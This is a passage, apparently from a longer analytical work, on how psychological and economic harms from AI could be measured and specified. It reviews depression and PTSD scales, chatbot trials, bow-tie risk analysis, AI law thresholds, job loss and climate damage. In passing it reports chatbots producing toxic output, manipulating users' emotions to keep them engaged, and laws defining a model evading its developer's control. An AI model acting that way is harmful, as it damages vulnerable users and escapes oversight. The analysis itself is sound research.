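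The boundary at 10 has stronger support. Mental health professionals interviewed 580 of the patients who had filled in the questionnaire. A score of 10 or more picked out 88% of those with major depression and wrongly flagged 12% of the others. Where most people aren't depressed, that rate produces many false alarms. In *Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Scores Do Not Accurately Estimate Depression Prevalence*, Levis, Benedetti and colleagues (2020) pooled 44 studies with 9,242 participants and found that 24.6% scored 10 or more, while interviewers diagnosed major depression in 12.1%. A guarantee about the share of users who score 10 or more would therefore concern about twice as many people as have major depression.

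People's answers to the nine items tend to agree with one another. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed the same students three times, and Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, was 0.88 or 0.89 each time. But the total is a sum of ranks, like the Injury Severity Score. Sleeping badly nearly every day adds three points, the same as feeling nearly every day that one would be better off dead. There are 18,351 different sets of answers that total exactly 10.

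Clinicians can diagnose post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) with a structured interview, the Clinician-Administered PTSD Scale. The interviewer rates 20 symptoms from 0 to 4 and counts those scoring 2 or more. A diagnosis requires at least one symptom of intrusion, such as flashbacks, one of avoidance, two of altered mood or beliefs and two of heightened arousal. The symptoms must have lasted more than a month and caused distress or impairment. These rules come from the American diagnostic manual, the DSM-5, so the cut-off rests on professional agreement, as it does for the Abbreviated Injury Scale. Because 636,120 combinations of symptoms meet the cut-off, the diagnosis also covers very different illnesses.

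Trained interviewers apply the rules consistently. In *The Clinician-Administered PTSD Scale for DSM-5* (2018), Weathers, Bovin and colleagues tested the current version on US military veterans. They measured agreement on the diagnosis with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, and found values of 0.78 to 1.00 between raters, depending on the scoring rule, and 0.83 when the veterans were interviewed a second time. Independent observers can therefore agree on whether this harm occurred, at least in the population tested, which they cannot reliably do for concussion.

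Doctors can diagnose PTSD only in someone who has experienced a qualifying event, such as a threat of death, serious injury or sexual violence, but they can diagnose a fracture without knowing what caused it. Because the definition of PTSD includes a claim about its cause, it guarantees some relation between trauma and PTSD. Researchers need to find out whether more trauma leads to more PTSD.

### Trauma load

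Much of the evidence comes from survivors of war. Mollica, McInnes and colleagues (1998) interviewed 993 Cambodian adults in a refugee camp on the Thai border for *Dose-Effect Relationships of Trauma to Symptoms of Depression and Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder*. About a decade after the worst of the violence, people who had lived through more kinds of traumatic event had more symptoms.

*Psychological trauma and evidence for enhanced vulnerability for posttraumatic stress disorder* (Neuner et al., 2004) reports the same pattern in a larger survey around Uganda's West Nile region. Among 3,179 people, 31.6% of the men and 40.1% of the women met the criteria for PTSD. The PTSD rate rose from 23% among those who reported three or fewer types of event to 100% among those who reported 28 or more. The correlation between the number of types and the symptom score was 0.49, so the number of types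 explains about 24% of the variation in symptoms, which is more than the share of variation in annoyance that aircraft noise levels usually explain.

The dose in these studies is the number of different types of event a person has experienced, which researchers call *trauma load*. Someone shelled once and someone shelled fifty times both score one for shelling. *How to quantify exposure to traumatic stress?* compared this count with alternatives among 227 people in a region recovering from conflict, using R², a rough index of predictive power that runs from 0 to 1. The number of types predicted PTSD at any time in life better than a score that also counted how often events happened, with an R² of 0.25 against 0.19. For current PTSD, the score that included frequency did better, with 0.34 against 0.30. The best measure of exposure therefore depends on whether the researcher wants to predict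 lifetime or current PTSD.

The count also depends on the checklist. *Personal sense of coherence and posttraumatic stress symptoms among internally displaced women*, a study of women displaced by the conflict in Cameroon's English-speaking regions, used a general list of ten events and a second list of 20 that local experts had written for that conflict. The researchers removed war items from the general list to reduce double counting. Dividing the same history into 40 types of event would raise the scores and change the meaning of a limit such as "at most five", whereas a limit in newtons means the same thing in every laboratory.

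The events on any such list also do unequal damage, yet a trauma load of one could mean either a rape or a minor road accident. *Trauma and PTSD in the WHO World Mental Health Surveys* draws on interviews with 68,894 people in 24 countries about 29 kinds of trauma. Earlier researchers had mostly asked about each person's worst trauma, which exaggerates the danger of a typical one. The WHO researchers also asked about one chosen at random. They found that the risk of PTSD differed greatly between kinds of trauma and was highest after violence by other people.

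Weighting the events could fix some of this, since the surveys show roughly how dangerous each kind is. But the same kind of event means different things to different people. The checklist records the same entry for a soldier and a child who each see someone die. Part of the dose is what the person takes the event to mean, and researchers usually learn that from the same person whose symptoms they are trying to predict.

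Gerald Rosen and Scott Lilienfeld criticized the diagnosis more broadly in *Posttraumatic Stress Disorder: An Empirical Evaluation of Core Assumptions* (2008). The diagnosis assumes that a distinct class of events causes a distinct syndrome, but they concluded that almost none of its core assumptions had compelling or consistent support. People can develop the same symptoms after events that don't qualify as traumatic, many who experience qualifying events never develop them, and findings on whether greater exposure leads to more symptoms vary from study to study. Exposure data also usually come from memory. Someone who is suffering may recall more events, or describe them as worse, in which case the symptoms would raise the measured exposure.

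The Ugandan results make it hard to believe that there is no relation, since recall bias alone would have to account for the difference between 23% and 100%. But they don't resolve the objection about memory, and newer syntheses have the same weakness. A 2025 dose-response meta-analysis, *Cumulative exposure to childhood adversity and risk of adult psychosis*, combined 20 studies with 59,975 participants, though it measured psychosis rather than PTSD. Eleven of the studies were cross-sectional and nine compared patients with controls, so none followed people forward from the adversity to the illness. Fifteen measured exposure by self-report. Pooling such studies makes the estimated curve more precise but doesn't establish the direction of causation.

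### Childhood adversity

Researchers can address the objection about memory by recording the exposure before the harm appears. Baldwin, Caspi and colleagues (2021), in *Population vs Individual Prediction of Poor Health*, used two studies that followed children from early life, one in Britain and one in Dunedin, New Zealand. Researchers recorded adverse childhood experiences, such as abuse, neglect, domestic violence and parental separation, as the children grew up. Each child's score is the number of types of experience recorded, as with trauma load.

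In the British study, each additional type of adversity was associated with a 14% higher risk of a mental health problem at age 18. Of the 259 children with four or more types, 56% had such a problem, compared with 33% of the 659 with none. In Dunedin, the increase was 17% per type at age 45. After the researchers adjusted for sex, family circumstances and earlier health problems, the increases were 10% in the British study and 15% in Dunedin. The two groups of children were born about 20 years apart on opposite sides of the world, so this relation holds up in new circumstances rather better than the noise curves did.

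These data allow a rough risk curve. Starting from 33% and multiplying by 1.14 for each type of adversity gives a risk of 0.33 × 1.14ⁿ for n types, which is about 55% at n = 4, close to the observed 56%. The formula fails at n = 9, the top of the scale, where it exceeds 100%. Even with a limit of zero adversity, a third of the children would still have had a mental health problem. A guarantee could therefore sensibly limit only the additional risk, and that requires the relation to be causal. The score counts mental illness in the family as an adversity, and children may inherit some of that risk, so part of the gradient could exist even if the experiences had no effect.

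Predictions for individuals were poor. In both countries, if we pick at random one person who developed a mental health problem and one who didn't, the first has the higher score 58% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. A rule that flagged children with four or more adversities would have flagged 113 who had no mental health problem at 18 and missed at least the 216 who did despite a score of zero. Meehan, Lewis and Danese (2026), in *Debate*, call individual prediction from these scores consistently poor and warn that errors may affect some demographic groups more than others. Two of the three also worked on the 2021 analysis, so their assessment is not independent.

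The Dunedin researchers also asked participants at 38 to recall their childhoods. The recalled scores agreed only moderately with the records (a correlation of 0.47 and a kappa of 0.31), so the same adversity score identifies different people depending on when adversity is assessed. The recalled scores predicted mental health at 45 slightly better than the records did, with 63% of comparisons correct against 58%. Recall may add information that social workers and teachers never had. It may also reflect participants' mental health at 38, which would itself predict their mental health at 45.

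As with aircraft noise, a guarantee about groups is still possible if adversity causes even part of the extra risk, but nobody could promise a particular child that they will stay well if their score stays below some limit.

### What chatbot trials assigned and what users chose

Unlike trauma researchers, a chatbot's designer controls much of the exposure and can log every word of it. Researchers can also randomly assign people to different chatbots. Researchers from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI did this with 981 people for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). They varied whether people typed or spoke to the chatbot, how expressive its voice was, and whether the conversations were personal, impersonal or open-ended. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic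 use.

The assigned conditions made no significant difference. People who chose to use the chatbot more did worse, whatever their condition. The researchers randomly assigned who heard an expressive voice, but participants chose how long to talk, so the trial does not show that heavy use caused them to do worse.

Suppose, for illustration, that 20% of people are lonely, that 40% of lonely people become heavy users of a chatbot compared with 10% of everyone else, and that the chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Half of the heavy users will then be lonely, compared with 14% of the light users. Even if the chatbot ended loneliness for a quarter of its lonely heavy users, 37.5% of heavy users would still be lonely, and the chatbot would still look harmful. A developer who used a dose-response curve from such data to cap everyone's hours would meet the limit without preventing any loneliness.

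There is some evidence that people do sort themselves this way. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes research in which users with small offline networks were more likely to turn to a chatbot mainly for companionship, and this use was associated with lower well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) proposes a path in the other direction, in which sustained companionship with AI reduces human contact and thereby lowers well-being. Both can be true, and a correlation between hours of chatbot use and loneliness combines the two effects.

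Large surveys run into the same difficulty. Perlis, Gunning and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults*, surveyed 20,847 people in spring 2025, about a tenth of whom used AI every day. Of the daily users, 32.0% scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire, against 25.9% of the others. After adjustment for age, income and other characteristics, daily users' odds of scoring that high were 29% higher. Scores did not rise steadily with use. Compared with people who never used AI, those who used it once a day scored 1.08 points higher and those who used it several times a day scored 0.86 points higher, but both estimates are uncertain enough that a modest rise is possible. Perlis and colleagues say that the data are equally consistent with AI use causing depressive symptoms, depression leading to AI use, and neither causing the other.

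They also found that personal use was associated with higher scores, but use for work or school was not. *Beyond Frequency*, a survey of Chinese university students, distinguished more types of use. How often the students used AI had no association with depressive symptoms. Searching for information and translating were associated with slightly fewer symptoms, while writing assistance, programming and companionship were associated with slightly more. The association was a little stronger for programming than for companionship, which suggests that these coefficients reflect differences between students who do different things at university more than AI's effects on them. Either way, hours of AI use, like traumatic events, are not uniform doses.

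### A dose that researchers could set

To measure the chatbot's own effect, researchers need to assign the dose. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) came closest to doing this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They trained a *steering vector*, a set of numbers added to a language model's internal activations, that made the model's replies warmer and more relationship-seeking. They varied the strength of this behaviour by multiplying the vector by a number λ between −1 and +1. In a calibration study with 297 people, the perceived strength rose linearly with λ.

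They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five values of λ. Participants talked to the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, about either personal matters or government policy, with the topic also assigned at random. In the resulting dose-response curve, attachment rose with λ up to about 0.5 and then fell, because the most effusive version put people off. A single limit d* would therefore not be enough. A designer would have to identify every safe value of λ, and values just above the peak might be worse than those far above it. Too little warmth also had a drawback. Among participants who chose to say goodbye to the coldest version at the end, 15.8% felt worse afterwards, compared with 2.0–3.5% for the other versions.

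Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones (λ above zero) increased sadness at the end of each week's conversations by 6 points out of 100, and the wish for future AI companionship by nearly as much. They had no discernible effect on emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and general well-being (estimated difference 0 standard deviations, 95% confidence interval −0.05 to +0.05). Talking about personal matters instead of policy left people with slightly worse emotional health, by 0.06 standard deviations. A comparison with people in a separate study who had only one conversation suggests that the policy group improved while the personal group stayed the same, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to the two studies.

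Whether the warm versions did harm depends on how harm is defined. Kirk and colleagues also looked for people who, over the month, liked the model less but felt sadder when conversations ended, which they regard as a sign of developing dependence. They estimate that one extra person in every 23 shows this pattern with a warm model instead of a cold one, and one in every 11 when the conversations are also personal. The trial found a good deal of harm if this pattern counts, but none if harm means a decline in mental health. Better data would not settle which definition is right, though following these people for longer could show whether the pattern leads to illness.

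Other trials give similarly modest results. Guingrich and Graziano, in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), assigned people to talk to Replika, a companion chatbot, or to play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), the trial had 183 participants, ran for 21 days and found no overall effect on loneliness or social health. With two groups of that size, a simple comparison has a margin of error of about 0.3 standard deviations, so it could have missed a moderate effect. At a follow-up four weeks later, the word games were more habit-forming. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024) reports that people who used a chatbot daily for a week felt less lonely after each session, and on most days less lonely than a control group. But loneliness also fell in the control group over the week, so the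 fall among chatbot users does not by itself measure the chatbot's effect.

### Rare and severe harm

Kirk and colleagues found a narrow interval around zero for the average effect of a warm model compared with a cold one, over a month of short conversations with British adults. A verifier can use this interval to set an upper bound on the average effect, but a few users could still be badly harmed without the average moving outside it. If one user in a thousand deteriorated by three standard deviations, enough to turn an ordinary state of mind into a crisis, the average would move by only 0.003 standard deviations, which is far inside the interval.

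Counting severe cases directly would require much larger trials. If none of the 1,820 people who finished the four weeks had suffered severe harm, the 95% upper limit on its rate would be about 1 in 600. In a service with 100 million users, that rate would mean about 165,000 people severely harmed.

Researchers also can't get results faster by raising the dose until people break down, because no ethics committee would approve a trial designed to cause a depressive episode. Cadavers stood in for living people in the skull-fracture tests, but nothing can stand in for a person in despair. Kirk and colleagues gave participants a button for reporting harm and ending the session, monitored their welfare and kept the conversations short. These precautions were right, but they make the experiment unlike the cases that cause most concern, in which a vulnerable person talks to a chatbot for hours a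 day without anyone watching. Extending the curve to those cases would require assuming its shape outside the measured range.

Researchers can learn about severe harm by studying events they did not cause, as they do with war. Companies could compare regions or periods in which a product changed for reasons unrelated to users' mental health, or randomly offer some heavy users a tool for limiting their time. Such studies would address the objection about self-selection without pushing anyone towards harm. They would need good records of serious outcomes, which chat logs do not contain.

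### The case for including psychological harm in safety assessments

Engineers assess risks without waiting for complete curves. *Risk of What?* (Fearnley, Cairns et al., 2025), a draft from a group based mainly at the University of York, argues that safety assessments of AI should cover psychological harm now. The traditional focus on physical harm worked while systems were simple, separate from one another and limited in the harm they could do, but it leaves out much of the harm conversational AI can do to people.

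They describe three ways in which AI causes psychological harm. The first is toxic content. Google's Gemini chatbot, asked about households led by grandparents, called the user a burden on society and asked them to die. The second is manipulation, where a system exploits what it has learned about a user's emotions to keep them engaged. They cite the lawsuit over Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old who killed himself after long daily conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. The company denied the allegations. The third is burnout. Dora, an automated assistant that phones patients in the British health service, might take over the easy consultations and leave clinicians with only the hard ones.

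The proposal sets a low threshold for psychological harm, defining it as emotional or mental suffering or distress, from passing frustration to a mental illness. Fearnley and colleagues fear that a higher threshold, such as a diagnosis, would not reflect how users experience harm. They argue that a frustrating chatbot can still be safe, because the risk may be acceptable. But if frustration counts, nearly every regular user will eventually be harmed, and a limit on the probability of harm becomes useless. The limit would then have to depend on a scale of severity, with cut-offs like those of the PHQ-9 depression questionnaire.

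They would leave out *systemic harm*, meaning broad damage to communities and institutions, such as discrimination, misinformation or the erosion of democratic norms. They argue that engineers cannot identify such effects by testing a model's outputs, because the effects are indirect and slow and depend on politics, culture and the economy. They also argue that including systemic harm would make safety cover almost everything undesirable. They borrow a comparison from the journalist Reed Albergotti, who asks readers to imagine the US workplace safety regulator also being responsible for discrimination and layoffs. They place systemic harms under ethical AI, a wider subject that includes safe AI.

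Fearnley and colleagues cite social media as a precedent. Britain's Online Safety Act of 2023 defines harm as "physical or psychological", and Australia has legislated to ban under-16s from social media, so lawmakers can clearly treat psychological harm as a matter of safety. The scientific evidence is weaker than Fearnley and colleagues suggest. They see ample evidence that social media can induce symptoms of depression, but Perlis and colleagues consider causation unproven. Perlis and colleagues cite two trials in which giving up social media had extremely small benefits, and a meta-analysis found none.

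The argument also depends on a clearer line between psychological and systemic harm than there is. Testing Dora's outputs would not reveal a clinician's burnout, which depends on how a hospital divides its work. Fearnley and colleagues count the distress of people whom faulty systems have wrongly accused of debt as psychological harm, though that distress begins with an institution. Excluding harms that nobody can trace from the system to the person would rule out some psychological harms and might admit some economic ones.

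### What a bow-tie diagram supplies

Fearnley and colleagues give *bow-tie analysis* as an example of how an existing method could cover psychological harm. The analyst draws a diagram with an undesired event in the middle, its causes on the left and its consequences on the right. In their example, the event is toxic output from a chatbot, one cause is that developers don't monitor the system closely enough, and the consequences are minor and major psychological harm. The analyst puts preventive controls, such as more adversarial testing, between the causes and the event. Controls meant to limit the damage, such as a cap on how much each person can use the system, go between the event and its consequences.

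Engineers can attach probabilities to such a diagram. In simple form,

P(severe harm) = P(toxic output) × P(controls fail, given toxic output) × P(severe harm, given that someone reads it)

Suppose a chatbot has 10 million conversations a day, 1 in 100,000 contains toxic output, and later controls stop half of these outputs from reaching the user. Fifty people a day then read something toxic. If one in ten of them suffers severe harm, five people are severely harmed each day, but if one in ten thousand does, one person is severely harmed every 200 days. Developers could use testing and monitoring to estimate how often toxic output occurs and how often the controls stop it. The thousandfold difference comes entirely from the dose-response relation, which here is the probability that someone who reads toxic output suffers severe harm.

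The bow-tie diagram in *Risk of What?* has no probabilities, and Fearnley and colleagues say it is only an illustration. They expect the missing knowledge to come from work with mental health professionals and better data on psychological risk. A bow-tie shows an assessor which probabilities are missing, and it can help a team choose sensible precautions before they are known. It can also make a control look better supported than it is. For example, a cap on use belongs on the diagram as a barrier against harm, but the evidence that heavy use causes harm comes mostly from people who chose to use the chatbot heavily.

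Rough judgments of likelihood and severity may be enough for a safety assessment that people review and revise. A verifier could try to avoid the third factor by treating every toxic message as a harm and proving that such messages are very rare, but this specification would be conservative only if all severe harm came from toxic messages. Dora could exhaust a hospital's clinicians without sending a toxic message, and a friendly chatbot could severely harm someone who talks to it for six hours a night instead of seeing other people.

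## Economic harm

Economic loss should be the easiest nonphysical harm to specify. It avoids several of the difficulties of measuring distress because money already supplies a unit. Dollar amounts have a true zero, so they form a ratio scale in Stevens's sense, and it makes sense to add or average losses. Two accountants with the same bank records should agree on how much a person lost, except where the answer depends on what she would have had otherwise.

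"Economic harm" can refer to three different quantities. A *loss in money* is how much poorer a person becomes. A *loss in welfare* is how much worse the person's life goes as a result. A *loss to an economy* is a fall in what a country or region produces, which economists usually measure as gross domestic product (GDP). If a chatbot helps a fraudster take $5,000 from a pensioner, she loses money and welfare, but GDP may not change. A hurricane that destroys houses makes their owners poorer, but rebuilding the houses adds to GDP.

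### From money to welfare

Economists usually assume that a dollar matters more to a poor person than to a rich one. A common way to express this is logarithmic utility, u(w) = ln w, where w is a person's wealth. The welfare she loses when her wealth falls by an amount L is then

ln w − ln(w − L) = ln( w / (w − L) )

If utility is logarithmic in wealth, losing $5,000 reduces the welfare of someone who had $10,000 by ln 2, or about 0.693. For someone who had $1,000,000, the reduction is ln(1,000,000 / 995,000), or about 0.005. The poorer person's welfare loss is about 138 times as large. The millionaire would have to lose $500,000 to lose as much welfare, because logarithmic utility treats equal percentage losses as equal.

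Nothing in the bank records favours the logarithm over other curves. It belongs to a family in which the value of an extra dollar is proportional to w^(−η), and the number η sets how quickly that value falls as people get richer. The ratio between the two losses depends heavily on η:

| η | Welfare loss of the poorer person, as a multiple of the millionaire's |
|---|---|
| 0 (every dollar counts the same) | 1 |
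| 0.5 | 12 |
| 1 (logarithm) | 138 |
| 1.26 | about 500 |
| 2 | 19,900 |

The value 1.26 comes from *The Marginal Utility of Income* (2008), in which Layard, Mayraz and Nickell compared people's incomes with their reported happiness in surveys from more than 50 countries. Their method treats the steps on a happiness scale as equal, the kind of assumption Michell objected to. So converting money to welfare brings back the measurement problem that money seemed to avoid.

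The table also gives a unit of utility the same weight whoever loses it. A designer could instead weight each person's utility in proportion to her wealth, which would lower the ratio for logarithmic utility from 138 to about 1.4. Some climate models that divide the world into regions use similar weights, named after the economist Takashi Negishi, because without them the optimal policy in the model would include large transfers from rich regions to poor ones.

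As with grades of injury, a threshold for each person avoids both choices. The rule "no user loses more than a tenth of her savings" forbids the same losses whatever the value of η, but it doesn't determine how to weigh one large loss against many small ones. A limit on total losses in dollars does determine this, but not very sensibly, since a limit of $1 million would let a system take half the savings of 200 people who have $10,000 each.

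### Billion-dollar thresholds in AI law

Two American states have put a dollar figure into laws on the most capable AI models. California's Senate Bill 53, reprinted in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027, and its wording, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), is almost identical. Both laws define a catastrophic risk as "a foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to "more than one billion dollars in damage to, or loss of, property".

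The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft. Property may be tangible or intangible, but a fall in share value does not count, according to the New York State Senate's *Loss of equity* (2026) for New York and AGORA's text for California.

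Lawmakers halved the number of people in these thresholds but kept the dollar figure the same. An analysis by the California State Assembly describes an earlier draft of the Californian bill with a threshold of more than 100 people, or more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". New York's original act covered death or serious injury to at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in damages, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). If the two thresholds were treated as equally bad, the value placed on each casualty would have risen from $10 million to $20 million, though neither law claims that they are equivalent.

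The definitions leave out much of what an economist would call harm. If an AI system helped employers cut the pay of two million workers by $1,000 a year, the workers would lose $2 billion a year. This loss would not qualify, because it would involve no single incident and none of the listed conduct.

After an incident, insurers and courts could estimate whether the damage exceeded $1 billion, with some argument about what counts as property. The laws make use of what is known after an incident by requiring developers to report it. A developer in California must report a critical safety incident, which includes harm from a catastrophic risk, within 15 days of discovering it. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* allows 72 hours from when the developer determines, or has grounds to believe, that one has occurred. Neither law gives a probability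 at which a risk becomes "material". Large developers set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and publish them.

A guarantee would need the probability beforehand, and very large losses are hard to predict from ordinary ones. Suppose, with invented figures, that 10 of 1,000 recorded cyberattacks cost more than $10 million, and that losses above that level follow a power law, a common model for such data:

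P(loss > x) = 0.01 · ($10 million / x)^α

If the best estimate of α is 1, the chance that an attack costs more than $1 billion is 1 in 10,000. But a rough 95% interval for α, based on only ten large losses, runs from about 0.4 to 1.6, so the chance could be from about 1 in 600 to 1 in 170,000. These estimates assume that future attacks will resemble past ones, which is doubtful if a new kind of model carries them out.

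A verifier may not need the dollar figure. The harm counts only if the model does one of the listed things, so any upper limit on the probability of that conduct is also an upper limit on the probability of the harm. The billion dollars would then matter only for deciding which conduct is worth forbidding. For the cyberattack part of the definition, a requirement that the system never gain unauthorised access to another computer would be a conservative specification. "Expert-level assistance" with a weapon is much harder to write as a formal condition.

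### Job loss and mortality

Economists have also estimated how economic events lead to harms that anyone can verify. In *Job Displacement and Mortality*, Sullivan and von Wachter (2009) matched national death records up to 2006 with the earnings records of 21,573 Pennsylvania men who had kept the same main employer from 1974 to 1979. They counted a man as displaced if he left between 1980 and 1986 and his firm's workforce in the following year was at least 30% below its earlier peak. By this definition, 7,256 of the men were displaced.

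Sullivan and von Wachter then estimated a model of the form

ln( p / (1 − p) ) = δ·D + terms for earlier earnings, age and calendar year

Here p is the probability that a man alive at the start of a year dies during it, and D is 1 if he has been displaced and 0 if not. Because p is small, δ is roughly the proportional rise in the death rate. Death rates were 50–100% higher than expected in the years just after the job loss, and still 10–15% higher 20 years later. If the increase lasted for life, a man displaced at 40 would lose 1 to 1.5 years of life expectancy. Displacement near retirement had little effect.

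Firms may lay off their least healthy workers first. To test whether this explained their results, Sullivan and von Wachter compared everyone at firms with mass layoffs, including the men who kept their jobs, with workers at stable firms. A manager's choice of whom to dismiss can't affect that comparison, and after rescaling, the long-run effect was of similar size. They also left out of the main analysis anyone who died in the year of the layoff, since a man who left his firm by dying would otherwise be counted as having lost his job. This is much better evidence of causation than researchers have for heavy chatbot use.

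The evidence is good enough for a rough calculation. In the comparison group, 3.67 of every 1,000 men died each year between 1987 and 1993. Raising that rate by 10–15% would add about 0.4 to 0.6 deaths a year per 1,000 displaced men, and raising it by 50–100% would add 1.8 to 3.7. An engineer could use such figures to limit how many layoffs an AI system may recommend, if the people affected were like these men.

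That condition is serious. The study covers only men because few women had such stable jobs in the 1970s. Sullivan and von Wachter think the severity of Pennsylvania's recession may have made the effect larger than usual. In the European studies they cite, displaced workers died at higher rates in Sweden and Norway but not in Finland. European countries have wider access to health insurance, and workers who lose a job there usually lose less in earnings.

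A yes-or-no measure of exposure is also crude, and the amount of earnings lost would be a finer measure of dose. Men who lost more had larger increases in mortality. However, a man who becomes depressed after a layoff may both earn less and die sooner, even if the lower earnings do him no harm. Sullivan and von Wachter therefore compared groups of workers whose industry, age or type of employer predicted a larger or smaller loss. In their broader samples, the relation between lost earnings and mortality was 40–50% weaker among groups than among individuals, and they don't claim either result is causal. The evidence that losing a job raises mortality is stronger than the evidence that each lost dollar does.

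Combining the two harms in one figure requires further choices. Sullivan and von Wachter put the average worker's lost earnings at about $200,000 and value the lost years of life at about $100,000, assuming $5 million per statistical life. They write

total cost = lost earnings + α · value of lost life

where α lies between 0 and 1. If workers die sooner only because, with less money, they choose to spend less on their health, α is 0 and the total is $200,000. If job loss shortens their lives in ways they do not choose, such as through lost social status, α is 1 and the total is $300,000. The $100,000 matches what one gets by spreading $5 million evenly over a 75-year life. Spread over the 35 or so years that a man of 40 had left, the same $5 million would make the lost years worth about $214,000, more than the lost earnings.

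A verifier also cannot find the effect on a whole population by adding up the effects on individuals. Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and colleagues found in *Lives versus Livelihoods* that an increase in unemployment as large as that of the Great Recession lowers the average annual death rate in the United States by 2.3%, and that the effect lasts at least ten years. Reduced air pollution appears to be an important reason, according to their working paper. Sullivan and von Wachter saw no conflict between an earlier finding of this kind and their own, because long-serving workers who lose their jobs are a small fraction of the people a recession affects. A specification that forbids an AI system to raise the national death rate could therefore permit it to cause a recession, even if the people who lost their jobs died sooner.

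### Climate damage functions

Researchers can compare thousands of laid-off workers with their neighbours, but there is only one world economy. Climate economists have still tried to write down how much of its output is lost at each level of warming, in what they call a *damage function*. The best known is in DICE, a model by William Nordhaus, and it is quadratic:

D(T) = a · T²

T is the warming since pre-industrial times in degrees Celsius, and D is the share of output lost. In the 2017 version, the constant a is 0.00236, which gives a loss of 2.1% at 3°C and 8.5% at 6°C. Nordhaus chose it to fit a survey of published estimates, after adding 25% for damages that those estimates omitted.

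In *Climate Change Policy* (2013), the economist Robert Pindyck called the models' treatment of damage "completely ad hoc, with no theoretical or empirical foundation", and the models themselves close to useless for analysing policy. Economic theory doesn't imply that damage should rise with the square of temperature, and nobody has observed a modern economy at 6°C of warming. Martin Weitzman had already shown how much the choice of function matters by adding a term with a much higher power of temperature. His function and the quadratic one both give a loss of about 1% at 2°C, so evidence from mild warming could hardly distinguish between them, but at 6°C his gives a loss of 50%.

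More recent work estimates damages from local records of weather and output. *The economic commitment of climate change*, by Kotz, Levermann and Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, appeared in *Nature* in April 2024. It used 40 years of data from more than 1,600 regions and projected that by 2049 climate change would make global income 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Scimex's *Climate change is set to drop the world's income by 19%*, a page now marked as retracted, reports that the loss was six times the cost of limiting warming to the Paris targets. A forum of central bankers and financial supervisors based new scenarios on the study, according to the EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken*.

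Two critiques followed in the same journal. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang showed that the result depended heavily on Uzbekistan, where the economic data contained errors. Without that country, the projected loss by 2100 under high emissions fell from 62% to 23%. Christof Schötz pointed out that neighbouring regions tend to have good and bad years together, so the 1,600 regions provide less independent evidence than the study assumed, and its uncertainty ranges were too narrow.

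Kotz, Levermann and Wenz told Retraction Watch (2025) that they broadly agreed. They corrected the Uzbek data, added statistical controls and accounted for links between neighbouring regions. The central estimate for mid-century fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. Bloomberg explains in *Climate Study Widely Used by Central Banks Retracted Over Errors* (2025) that these changes were too fundamental for a correction, so the three withdrew the paper in December 2025 and planned to submit a new version. The Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research maintains in *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) that the damages still outweigh the costs of mitigation, but notes that the revised analysis had not yet passed peer review.

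### Beyond the observed shocks

Even with correct data, the largest source of uncertainty would remain. Studies of this kind compare a region's output in unusually warm years with its output in ordinary years. The temperature differences are often a degree or less and soon pass, but the studies use them to project the effects of several degrees of lasting warming, after people have had decades to adapt.

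Suppose a warm year reduces a region's output by 1%. If output recovers as soon as the weather does, permanent warming of the same size keeps output 1% lower than it would have been. If the warm year instead slows growth by one percentage point and the region never catches up, then after 50 years of permanent warming, output is nearly 40% lower than it would have been. A few decades of data may fit both accounts about equally well.

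In *The GDP-Temperature Relationship* (2021), Newell, Prest and Sexton tested how well data can distinguish between such models. They estimated 800 plausible versions and found that many, including some with no temperature effect, were statistically indistinguishable in how well they predicted data not used to fit them. Among the best-performing models in which temperature affects growth, the 95% interval for the effect on GDP in 2100 ran from a loss of 84% to a gain of 359%. Estimates from models in which temperature affects only the level of output clustered around losses of 1–3%.

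This difficulty is smaller for the head-injury curve because the cadaver impacts ranged from well below the legal limit to well above it. Job loss is an intermediate case. Sullivan and von Wachter's data cover ordinary mass layoffs, after which most of the men found fairly steady work at lower pay. If AI systems eliminated whole occupations within a few years, many people would have no similar work to move to, and we could infer little about their risk of death from the Pennsylvanian death rates.

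Economists reply that a government that leaves climate damage out of its calculations, because it won't choose a damage function, in effect sets the damage at zero. They add that researchers can study adaptation directly, for instance by comparing how much a heatwave raises mortality in places that are used to heat and places that aren't. Policy may also require only a rough answer. If damages of 19% were six times the cost of mitigation, that cost was about 3% of income, and even the bottom of the revised range, 6%, is about twice as high. Pindyck supports a carbon tax despite his low opinion of the models.

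These are good reasons to act on an uncertain damage function. They are less useful to a verifier, which needs an upper limit on the loss, because 31% is only the top of a likely range from one disputed method. A designer could instead restrict a system to actions whose economic effects stay within the range researchers have observed. That might be practical for software that advises one company on redundancies, but if millions of firms adopt a model at once, its developer has no comparable past event on which to base the limit.

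## Harm to what people believe and know

*Epistemic harm* is damage to what people believe, know or are able to find out. Statisticians can measure the error in a belief almost as exactly as accountants can measure a financial loss, by comparing how confident a person is in a statement with whether the statement is true. Epistemic harm therefore looks like a good candidate for formal specification where there is an agreed truth. However, the largest experiments on how AI changes minds concern political opinions, which often have no agreed truth.

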